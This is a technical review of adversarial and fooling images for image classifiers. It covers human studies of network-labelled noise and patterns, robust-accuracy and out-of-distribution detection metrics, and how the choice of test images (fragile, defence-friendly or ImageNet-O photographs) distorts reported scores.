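| Patterns | 48 labels, say what it is | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | Eight images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
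| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions of the 48-label tasks. Someone who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, and so did half of the people who matched it on one. By this count, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in these two tasks matched the network on even half of the images.

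### Guessing from a short list

People can beat chance without recognising anything. Suppose the colour and shape of a blob let someone rule out 38 of the 48 labels, and the network's label is always among the remaining ten. Guessing among those ten would match the network's label 10% of the time, about the rate in the table. With the same knowledge, the person would score about 90% when choosing between two labels, because the random alternative would be one they had ruled out in 38 cases out of 47, and they would guess right in half of the others. The measured two-label score was lower, at 74%, probably because many of the patterns gave no useful clue.

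The results for individual images fit this explanation. In the 48-label task, people chose the network's label no more often than chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. A few others, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the object named. On average, the network's label was about the ninth or tenth most popular answer.

Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people had truly recognised most of the images. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one, and pointed out that a classifier can't express this difference because it has to pick a label. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain the network's confidence. Dujmović's team took ten of the patterns that a network had classified with over 99% confidence, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, and gave people four labels to choose from for each. When the three alternatives were random,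 people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared some visible feature with the pattern, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

The choice of image mattered just as much. Nguyen's searches had produced five patterns for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which looked most and least like the class. A new group then agreed with the network's labels well above chance for the patterns judged most like the class and below chance for those judged least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

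Results for static were also mixed. People did no better than chance on static that Nguyen's team had evolved to fool a digit network. Dujmović's team also made new static with a gradient search. The search started from random pixels and stopped when AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave the target class over 99% confidence. People had to pick the right image out of three and again performed at chance, and no single image scored significantly above chance. One possible reason for the difference from Zhou and Firestone's result, which neither team tested, is that a long evolutionary search leaves visible traces of the object, while a gradient search can reach high confidence with changes too faint for people to use.

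In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. If the networks agreed because they had all found something that people can see too, people should have chosen that label more often. But they still chose it slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were plausible. Together, the five experiments showed only that people guessed above chance when the alternatives were random, and that a small number of patterns really resembled what the networks called them. It is therefore reasonable to say that no label is correct for most static, but a patterned image needs to be checked with people before saying the same of it.

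### Small changes to photographs

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbing a photograph can influence how people see it without changing what they say it shows. In their most informative experiment, people saw two copies of one photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, one copy was altered to raise a network's score for "cat" and the other to raise its score for "truck", although the photograph showed neither. People had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Someone who just picked the more distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions.

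When each pixel value could change by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy altered towards the named class 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Lapses of attention pull people's scores towards 50%, but Veerabadran's team considered this a minor factor. People's bias grew as the limit was raised, up to 16 steps. Even at 16, people made few mistakes when classifying a single altered picture, so the original label was still right.

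People often fail to notice such changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some photographs were altered spotted 42% of the altered ones at a limit of 16 steps and 27.4% at 8. Visibility also depends on the attack. When people had to pick out the more heavily altered half of a mixed set of images, all made with a limit of 16 steps, they picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from another.

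Changes designed on adversarially trained networks affect people much more than changes designed on ordinary ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. Changes made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. When the changes were made with an adversarially trained version, under the same limit on their size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. It still took changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as those of networks of the same type.

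That experiment allowed a total distance of 30 across 150,528 pixel values. Changing every value by the common limit of 8/255 gives a distance of only about 12, so the result does not show that ordinary robustness tests usually change what people see. They sometimes do, though. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 CIFAR-10 test photographs that a highly robust network misclassified under attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. Using judgements from people and GPT-4, the researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning the original label was no longer reliable. These were 28% of the network's errors, but only about 7% of the 10,000 test photographs.

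*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives an anecdote about a lecture audience that agreed with the attacker's target label for some photographs altered by attacks limited to 8/255. The audience chose from a short list of classes, so this is weak evidence that they recognised the target.

### Noise that matches a photograph inside the network

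The searches described so far aim for a label or a confidence level. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a stricter target. They recorded a network's internal responses to a photograph at one layer, then adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same responses there. They called the result a model metamer. If the match is close, the later layers also respond almost identically, and the network gives the noise the photograph's label.

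About 20 people in each experiment sorted these images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Images matched at early layers looked much like the original photographs. People recognized fewer of the images matched at deeper layers, and how many they recognized at the last layers depended on how the network was trained.

| Training | People's recognition of images matched at late layers |
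|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ten networks) | Near chance |
| Self-supervised, without class labels | Approaching chance |
| Restyled pictures, to reduce reliance on texture | No better than ordinary training |
| Randomly perturbed pictures | Without the gain from adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better, but below recognition of photographs |

These images are therefore false positives for an ordinary network. Many look like noise to people, but the network responds to them almost exactly as it does to a photograph of, for example, a dog. Feather's team also warned that choosing from 16 categories inflates the scores, since people can sometimes guess the category of a badly distorted image.

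More robustness did not reliably make the images easier for people to recognise. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and human recognition was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Recognition by other networks was a better predictor of human recognition. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of what people fail to recognise is specific to a single network.

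If so, matching several networks at once should produce clearer images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that it did for groups of convolutional networks, although other networks judged the images, not people. Dujmović's images fooled ten networks and were still unclear to people, but they only had to produce the same label. Matching the networks' internal responses to a real photograph constrains an image much more.

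### When the search draws the object

Gradient ascent on an adversarially trained classifier can turn noise into a picture of the target class. Adversarial training keeps the classifier from relying on features that a change within the size limit used in training could erase.

Suppose every dog photograph in a training set contains a faint checkerboard, 2 steps above and below the normal brightness, and every cat photograph contains the reverse pattern. An ordinary network can tell dogs from cats by the checkerboard alone. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 8 steps can swap one pattern for the other with changes of 4, so the checkerboard becomes useless under adversarial training. A dark muzzle differs from pale fur by far more than 8 steps, so the attacker can't erase it. The network has to rely on features like the muzzle, and a search that raises its "dog" score has to produce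 something similar. *MAGIC* (2022) cites a related conjecture that adversarial training keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They trained an ImageNet classifier against changes of up to 3 in total distance. To generate an image, they took 60 gradient steps towards a class and let the image move a distance of up to 40 from its starting point. The results included recognisable animals and objects, although the classifier was only 45% accurate on photographs.

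For each class, Santurkar's team calculated the average of the photographs and how their pixel values vary together, then started these searches from random images with the same statistics. The starting images therefore already had some of their class's typical colours and coarse layout. Salvatore's searches on robust networks started from uniform noise instead, and produced recognisable images for only a few classes.

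Santurkar and colleagues did not test recognition with people. They used the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259, and those from the image generator BigGAN scored 233. But the team acknowledged that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can also fool the scoring classifier. BigGAN did better on a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones, where lower is better, scoring 7.4 to their 36.0.

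Gaziv's team tested people on images made from different base images with the same budget of 30. Each search aimed for one of nine animals. People chose that animal 60% of the time when the search started from ImageNet photographs, 51% for photographs of the same animals from other sources, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and 70% for uniform noise. Chance was about 11%. Noise may have done best because it contains no other object to compete with the target. But for some animals the images made from noise were often unconvincing, and people had only nine answers to choose from. When most people see a dog in an image made from noise, the network's "dog" label is no longer a false positive.

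A robust network can still give a clear picture the wrong label. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes testing for this by starting from noise, changing it until two networks disagree about its class, and asking people what they see. People's answers can agree with at most one of the networks, and nobody has to choose a correct label in advance. However, when both networks were robust, people often could not recognise the images.

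Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching the images BigGAN can produce instead of changing pixels directly. They made 1,008 images, each labeled differently by two of four robust ImageNet networks, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A person's answer matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time, and matched each network's label 49–51% of the time. Exactly one network in each pair could match a person's answer, so the four had to average about 50% whatever people chose.

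A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, since Reznik's team chose these images to make robust networks disagree.

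## How base images change a classifier's robustness score

Robust accuracy requires a right answer to check against. For $N$ test photographs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every change } \delta \text{ that the attack tries}\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A square of static has no $y_i$, so nobody can compute its robust accuracy.

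A tester could use the network's prediction before the attack in place of the correct label. For instance, GoogLeNet classified one of Rozsa's squares of noise as "velvet", and the tester could check whether an attack changes that prediction. But this would measure stability rather than accuracy, so a network that classified noise as "velvet" under every attack would score 100%.

### Scores for noise

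Tests on noise usually report the share of images to which a network assigns a confidence above some threshold. Suppose a network gives five noise images confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. The share is 40% with a threshold of 0.9 and 80% with a threshold of 0.5. Goodfellow's team used a threshold of 0.5, Salvatore's team usually used 0.9, and Hein's team used 0.95 for their clipped images, so their figures are not comparable.

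Mean confidence, 66% in this example, needs no threshold. However, it can hide a few very confident errors, and its minimum depends on the number of classes (10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet).

If a search starts from noise, the tester can also record how many steps it takes to reach a chosen class, or how far the image moves. The number of steps depends on the step size, so it is only comparable between searches with the same settings. Distance is easier to compare, although it is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would reach the class.

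None of these scores can be converted into robust accuracy, because a network could label 70% of attacked photographs correctly and still give a confident label to nearly every noise image.

### Fragile photographs

Scores also depend on which photographs the tester chooses. Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs takes a lot of computing, so many researchers use a sample, often of about 1,000. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) tests how much the choice of sample matters.

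They began with the 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They altered these with three attacks, including PGD with a limit of 38/255, and measured transfer, which is how often an image made to fool one network also gets a wrong label from another. They then drew 1,000 photographs at random, calculated their transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times.

PGD images made on ViT-B/16 transferred to ViT-L/16, a larger transformer, at an average rate of 44.7%. The rate ranged from 38.7% in the lowest draw to 51.2% in the highest, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The average total distance between the original and altered images ranged from 6.00 to 7.01.

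Ordinary sampling error explains nearly all of the 12.5-point gap in transfer rates. A rate of 44.7% measured on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws should be about 12 points apart. Two researchers who each draw one random sample will usually get rates within about 4 points of each other, which is a much smaller difference but can still reverse the ranking of two similar attacks.

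Choosing photographs non-randomly has a much larger effect. Ozbulak's team added random noise to each photograph or changed its brightness, without any attack. They called a photograph fragile if this changed at least one network's prediction, and hard otherwise. There were 9,615 fragile photographs and 9,410 hard ones. The table gives PGD transfer rates for some pairs of networks.

| Attack made on | Tested on | All photographs | Fragile | Hard |
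|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 48% | 75% | 24% |
| AlexNet | VGG-16 | 24% | 40% | 11% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 34% | 53% | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | 45% | 59% | 30% |

The VGG-16 rows show how this could mislead someone. On any one set of photographs, attacks made on DenseNet-121 transfer to VGG-16 better than attacks made on AlexNet. But a researcher who tested the AlexNet attack on fragile photographs and the DenseNet attack on hard ones would get transfer rates of 40% for AlexNet and 17% for DenseNet, and conclude the opposite.

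The split mostly reflects the weaker networks. Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's prediction on 36% of the photographs, but each transformer's prediction on only 3%. A photograph can therefore count as fragile even if noise doesn't change the transformers' predictions.

### Filtering out fragile photographs

Attacking every photograph to find the fragile ones takes a lot of computation, so Ozbulak's team looked for a way to identify them with less. They divided the network's second-highest class probability for the unaltered photograph by its highest. If these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.90, the ratio is 0.06 and one class is far more probable than the other. If they are 0.40 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.89 and a small change to the photograph may be enough to swap the top two classes.

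For the pair of transformers, PGD transferred 27.5% of the time on the tenth of Ozbulak's photographs with the lowest ratios and 72.8% on the tenth with the highest. When the team discarded the top and bottom quarters, the gap between the highest and lowest transfer rates among random draws fell from 12.5 points to 7.6. For attacks from AlexNet to SqueezeNet, the gap fell from 13.6 points to 10.8.

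The fall to 7.6 is hard to explain because the remaining photographs had an average transfer rate of 42.0%, and at that rate the highest and lowest of 10,000 random draws should still be about 11 points apart. The evidence better supports using the filter to detect when a sample contains too many easy photographs. The filter also makes the score apply to a narrower range of photographs, since it discards half of a set that already excluded every photograph that any of the seven networks got wrong.

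### Photographs that make a defence look stronger

The choice of photographs can also make a weak defence look good. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues looked for photographs that are hard to attack. They downloaded about a million pictures from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three networks all labelled correctly. They attacked these with PGD at a limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. Only 15,554, or 3.6%, kept their correct labels on all three networks.

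The team also tested VGG-16, which it had not used to select the robust photographs. Under the same attack, VGG-16 correctly labelled 54.1% of them, compared with at most 0.7% of randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 labelled nearly all the robust photographs correctly, as expected, since the team had used both networks to select them.

Pestana and colleagues proposed three scores for describing a set of test photographs:

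- The Adversarial Robust Dataset score is the share of images for which an attack of a given size fails to change the network's answer.
- The Adversarial Minimum Perturbation score is the smallest budget at which the attack changes a chosen share of the answers.
- The Adversarial Defense-friendly score is the share of attacked images that the network gets right with a defence in place.

The first score compares the network's prediction under attack with its own original prediction, so it could be computed on noise, where it would measure the "velvet" kind of stability.

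The team tested two defences that clean up an image before the network classifies it. BaRT applies a random series of transformations, such as blurring and JPEG compression. ResUpNet is designed to restore the image's brightness channel. The table shows VGG-16's scores under PGD with a limit of 0.01, using three sets of 5,000 robust photographs and three of 5,000 non-robust ones.

| Photographs | No defence | BaRT | ResUpNet |
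|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 51–53% | 56–59% | 66–68% |
| Non-robust | 3–4% | 6–8% | 16–27% |

A researcher who tested BaRT only on robust photographs could report a score of nearly 60%, although the network scores over 50% on them without a defence. BaRT added 4–6 points on the robust sets and 3–5 points on the others. The score on robust photographs is high mainly because the attack often fails on them even without BaRT. Reporting the undefended score on the same photographs would show this.

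Pestana's team also argued that a defence can more easily recover robust photographs after a successful attack. There is some support for this, as BaRT's net gain was about 10% of the robust photographs on which the attack had succeeded, compared with about 4% of the non-robust ones.

The robust photographs also include no examples of 396 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and they tend to have smoother textures than ordinary test photographs. A classifier that used only texture measurements could tell robust photographs from non-robust ones with 75% accuracy, and a retrained ResNet-152 reached 88.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

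Pestana and colleagues doubt that a network's top two scores show which photographs are robust. On ResNet-50, many non-robust photographs had a wider gap between the two highest raw scores than robust ones did. This conflicts somewhat with the correlation of 0.58 between PGD transfer and Ozbulak's ratio, which uses similar information. With a correlation of that size, the ratio can help describe a large sample but is unreliable for a single photograph.

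### Noise added to photographs

Ozbulak's fragile photographs were sensitive to both random noise and deliberate attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that the errors caused by noise and by attacks are closely related. Their noise tests start from photographs, so every noisy image has a correct label and the tester can calculate an error rate.

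The relationship is easiest to see with a flat boundary. Suppose a photograph lies at a distance $d$ from the boundary, and the tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is also Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, regardless of how many pixels the image has. If $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

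$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. A deliberate change about one twenty-fourth as large can therefore cause an error, even though the classifier is correct 99% of the time under random noise.

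Greatly reducing the network's error rate on noisy photographs moves the boundary only a little farther away. Cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million would increase the distance from 0.23 to about 0.48. An attack with a limit of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74. For the boundary to be that far away, the error rate at this noise level would have to be below one in $10^{60}$, which no test could measure. A network can therefore make no errors in thousands of noisy trials and still be easy to attack.

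Real boundaries are not perfectly flat. If they curve around the photograph, the nearest error could be much more than 0.23 away. But by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the boundary's shape.

Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula roughly predicted the distance to the nearest error in real image classifiers. They recommended that researchers who test a defence on adversarially perturbed photographs also test it on randomly corrupted images. If a defence moves errors further from the original images, it should usually also reduce errors on noisy images. If it does not, the attack used to test the defence may have failed to find nearby errors.

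### Classifiers that may abstain

A classifier that can decline to answer can respond correctly to pure noise by declining. A tester can then define an error the same way for noise and photographs, as a wrong label given with confidence above a threshold. Every label is wrong for pure noise, so every noise image that the classifier accepts is an error.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers to lower their confidence as a photograph moves away from its original. Each round of training works as follows:

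1. Take half of the photographs in the batch. For each one, search within the budget $\epsilon$ for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest confidence to any wrong class.
2. Measure the largest change to any pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, and compute

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

3. Train the network on the altered photograph with a mixed target. A share $\lambda$ goes to the correct class, and the remaining $1-\lambda$ is divided equally among all the classes.
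4. Train on the other half of the batch without altering it, using the ordinary labels.

$\rho$ controls how quickly the target confidence falls. With $\rho = 10$ and ten classes, the target for the correct class is 41% when the change is a tenth of the budget and 10.1% when it is half. At the full budget, the target is 10% for every class.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give a confident, correct answer everywhere within the budget, but gives it no guidance about images further away. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network can sensibly extend low confidence in every direction, but not a confident answer, because the image will eventually resemble something else. They illustrated this by gradually blending a handwritten 2 into a 7. Their network quickly became unsure between the two digits, while a network with ordinary adversarial training stayed confident even about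 blends that made no sense.

Lower confidence can also improve accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a dataset contains only two images with different labels, exactly $\epsilon$ apart, and the rarer one makes up 30% of the data. Ordinary adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points, so even the best possible classifier gets 30% of the data wrong. In Stutz's method, the target at distance $\epsilon$ is equal confidence in every class, so the classifier can still learn both correct labels.

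At test time, the team set the confidence threshold so that the classifier rejected at most 1% of the unaltered images it classified correctly. The classifier may reject an image from an attack that only changes the label, so they designed attacks to maximise confidence in a wrong class. For each type of budget, they used seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image.

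Stutz and colleagues also tested "distal" adversarial examples, which start from noise instead of a photograph. The term comes from *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), which used it for unrecognisable images that a classifier labels with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues report that their method was more robust than ordinary adversarial training on these images and on photographs with larger or different kinds of perturbation. They trained only on photographs, with and without small perturbations, whereas Hein's team had trained directly on noise.

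A classifier can have the same error rate on noise and photographs but still handle photographs less well. Rejecting static is the right answer, while rejecting an attacked photograph of a hummingbird avoids a false positive without telling the user that the picture shows a hummingbird.

If a classifier labels 40 of 100 attacked photographs correctly, mislabels 10 and rejects 50, its robust accuracy is 40%. Its error rate is 10% of all the photographs, or 20% of the 50 it accepted. A classifier that rejected every attacked image would make no errors on noise or photographs, but its robust accuracy on photographs would be zero. A fair comparison should therefore use the same threshold for noise and photographs and report how many photographs the classifier rejected.

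### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust classifiers, scores networks on perturbed test photographs, so a network can rank highly without being tested on adversarial images made from noise. The highly robust network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* had a robust accuracy of 73.7% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

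Even this figure depends on whether the labels are still correct after the attack. Leaving out the 727 attacked images that the researchers classed as invalid would raise the figure to about 79.5%. This correction is rough, because some of the images that the network classified correctly may also have become ambiguous after the attack.

Some highly robust networks have been tested with searches that start from noise, but the results are hard to compare with robust accuracy. To reach the hardest classes in Salvatore's 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the search had to move the noise about 14 times as far as an attack limited to 8/255 can move an image.

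By contrast, Sehwag's attacks from noise usually succeeded within that limit on an older adversarially trained network. But those attacks only had to produce the chosen label, while Salvatore's search required 90% confidence, and the networks were different. The two results therefore do not show how often a network with 73.7% robust accuracy would confidently label noise altered within the usual budget.

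## How base images change an out-of-distribution detector's score

Suppose an out-of-distribution detector gives an image $x$ the score $S(x)$, and its threshold $\tau$ accepts 95% of photographs of the trained classes. Its false-positive rate on a chosen set $Q$ of outside images is

$$\mathrm{FPR}(Q) = P_{x \sim Q}\big(S(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

A detector and a classifier together behave like the abstaining classifiers described earlier. But their false-positive rate depends on $Q$, even when the network, the score and the threshold stay the same.

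### Noise and photographs in the first tests

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, $S(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 as a baseline for later detectors. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary test data, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets as out-of-distribution images. They also used random noise.

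| Trained on | Outside images | AUROC | Average confidence on outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
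| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |

Noise was slightly easier to detect than scenes for the CIFAR-10 network and slightly harder for the CIFAR-100 network. On MNIST, the two kinds of noise were nine points apart. How hard noise is to detect therefore depends on both the network and the kind of noise.

The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on average about noise than about scenes, yet the detector was better at separating noise from familiar images. The AUROC depends on how often an outside image outscores a familiar one, so a few scenes with very high confidence can lower it more than many noise images with fairly high confidence.

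Papers often average the results over all their outside sets. A hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on each of three noise sets and 0.70 on each of three natural sets would average 0.85, which doesn't match its performance on either type of set. It never scores noise as more familiar than a familiar photograph, but it scores an outside photograph as more familiar than a familiar one 30% of the time. The same detector would average 0.95 with five noise sets and one natural set, and 0.75 with one noise set and five natural sets.

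Real detectors can be even more uneven across image sets. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is, on CIFAR-10 and tested it as a detector. Its AUROC was 100% on Gaussian noise but 15.8% on photographed house numbers, which it usually rated as more probable than CIFAR-10 photographs. On Rademacher noise, where every value is either the minimum or the maximum, its AUROC was 44.2%. The average over eight test sets was 65.8%.

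### Training on outliers

PixelCNN++ was one of several models on which Hendrycks's team tried Outlier Exposure, which trains a network on examples of outside images. For a classifier, the method adds a second term to the usual loss. If $x$ is a familiar photograph with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier and there are $K$ classes, training minimises

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')$$

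The first term is smaller when the network gives the right label a higher probability. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on the outlier. With ten classes, the sum in the second term, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is 2.30 when the probabilities are equal and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images.

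The training outliers were all natural images. For the CIFAR networks, they came from a large collection of small web pictures, with the CIFAR images removed. For the network trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they came from a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, minus the standard 1,000. None of the networks trained on the test outliers.

The table shows the false-positive rate before and after this training. Hendrycks's team counts outside images as positives, so each figure is the share of familiar photographs wrongly flagged as outside images. The last row uses the most similar outside set: CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 network, and other ImageNet classes for the Tiny ImageNet network.

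| Outside images | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network | Tiny ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4% → 0.7% | 54.3% → 12.1% | 72.6% → 45.4% |
| Rademacher noise | 47.6% → 0.5% | 39.0% → 17.1% | 51.7% → 49.0% |
| Synthetic blobs | 16.2% → 0.6% | 58.0% → 12.1% | 79.4% → 0.0% |
| Photographs of places | 47.5% → 17.3% | 70.4% → 49.8% | 63.6% → 0.4% |
| Most similar photographs | 43.5% → 28.0% | 64.9% → 62.1% | 67.3% → 11.6% |

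On CIFAR-10, training on photographs almost eliminated the errors on noise, even though the network was not trained on noise. It reduced errors less on other photographs, and least on those most like the training data. On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, errors on photographs of places nearly disappeared, but errors on noise stayed above 45%.

On Tiny ImageNet, the detector had trouble with noise partly because its confidence score uses only the largest probability. A score that compares all 200 probabilities with a uniform distribution raised the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%, with no further training. The retrained network was already responding differently to noise, but its largest probability did not show this well.

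There is much less evidence about transfer from noise to photographs. The team tried using training photographs with added noise as outliers, but the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of outside image. They gave no figures for this. Because they used noisy photographs rather than the pure noise Hein's team trained on, the test does not show how training on pure noise would affect the detection of photographs.

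Artificial outliers that look more like photographs did not work well either. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, training a network with outliers from an image generator raised its average false-positive rate from 32.3% to 37.3%, while fine-tuning that network on real photographs lowered the rate to 11.8%.

A CIFAR-10 network trained on outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes did clearly better than one trained on outliers from ten, but using more than 30 classes added little. Giving extra weight to the hardest outliers improved results on the most difficult sets but made the detector slightly worse on noise.

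### Photographs chosen because a classifier was confident

Most of the photographs in these tests came from datasets that look quite different from the training data. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected that local image statistics alone give some of these outside sets away. A detector can pass such a test without knowing anything about objects. They built ImageNet-O to remove this shortcut, in four steps:

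1. Take the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and delete everything that belongs to the standard 1,000.
2. Run the remaining photographs through a ResNet-50.
3. Keep those that it assigns to a trained class with high confidence.
4. Pick out visually clear examples by hand.

The final set has 2,000 unaltered photographs. The test treats 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution, and it includes photographs of things similar to the training classes, such as a *Tyrannosaurus* for a network trained to recognize *Triceratops*.

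The team scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outside images, and recall is the share of outside images that the detector flags. A detector that scores at random has the same precision at every level of recall, equal to the share of outside images in the test. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so the 200 familiar classes supply 10,000 images. Adding the 2,000 outside images makes 12,000, so the AUPR expected by chance is 2,000 out of 12,000, or 16.67%.

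With softmax confidence as the score, ResNet-50 reached 16.2%, slightly below chance, as expected because the team had kept only photographs that fooled a ResNet-50. But networks not used in the selection did about as badly, with AlexNet at 15.4%, DenseNet-121 at 16.1% and VGG-19 at 16.8%. The best results were 23.9% for a large convolutional network and 24.8% for DeiT-base, a transformer. Many networks therefore share the weaknesses that these photographs expose.

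Selection with one network can still distort a comparison. Suppose networks A and B are each wrongly confident about 100 of 1,000 out-of-distribution photographs, and 40 of these are the same. Both have a false-positive rate of 10%. If a tester keeps only the 100 that fool A, the rate becomes 100% for A and 40% for B, so B looks far better. Pestana's photographs were chosen because three networks resisted attacks on them, which biased comparisons in favor of those three networks.

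ResNet-50 was used to select the ImageNet-O images but does not rank last on them, so the distortion does not simply penalise that network. It may still favour networks that make different mistakes from a ResNet, such as transformers. The published scores don't show whether a higher score comes from this distortion or from better detection. A set chosen without any classifier, or with several different ones, would be fairer for ranking.

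### Trained classes in the outside photographs

Unlike noise, a photograph can accidentally show an object from a class the classifier was trained on, such as a goldfish. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of twelve test sets meant to contain nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and counted the images that showed one of those classes, ignoring unclear cases.

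| Test set | Images showing a trained class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels, such as the "hayfield" category in Places and the "hay" class in ImageNet. Others come from individual pictures, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures, or a plate beside a table knife.

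The 20.2% figure for ImageNet-O probably overstates how badly the original test is affected, because Bitterwolf's team counted objects from all 1,000 classes, while the original test treats only 200 as familiar. However, selecting photographs for high confidence tends to pick out those in which the classifier has correctly recognized an object from a class it was trained on.

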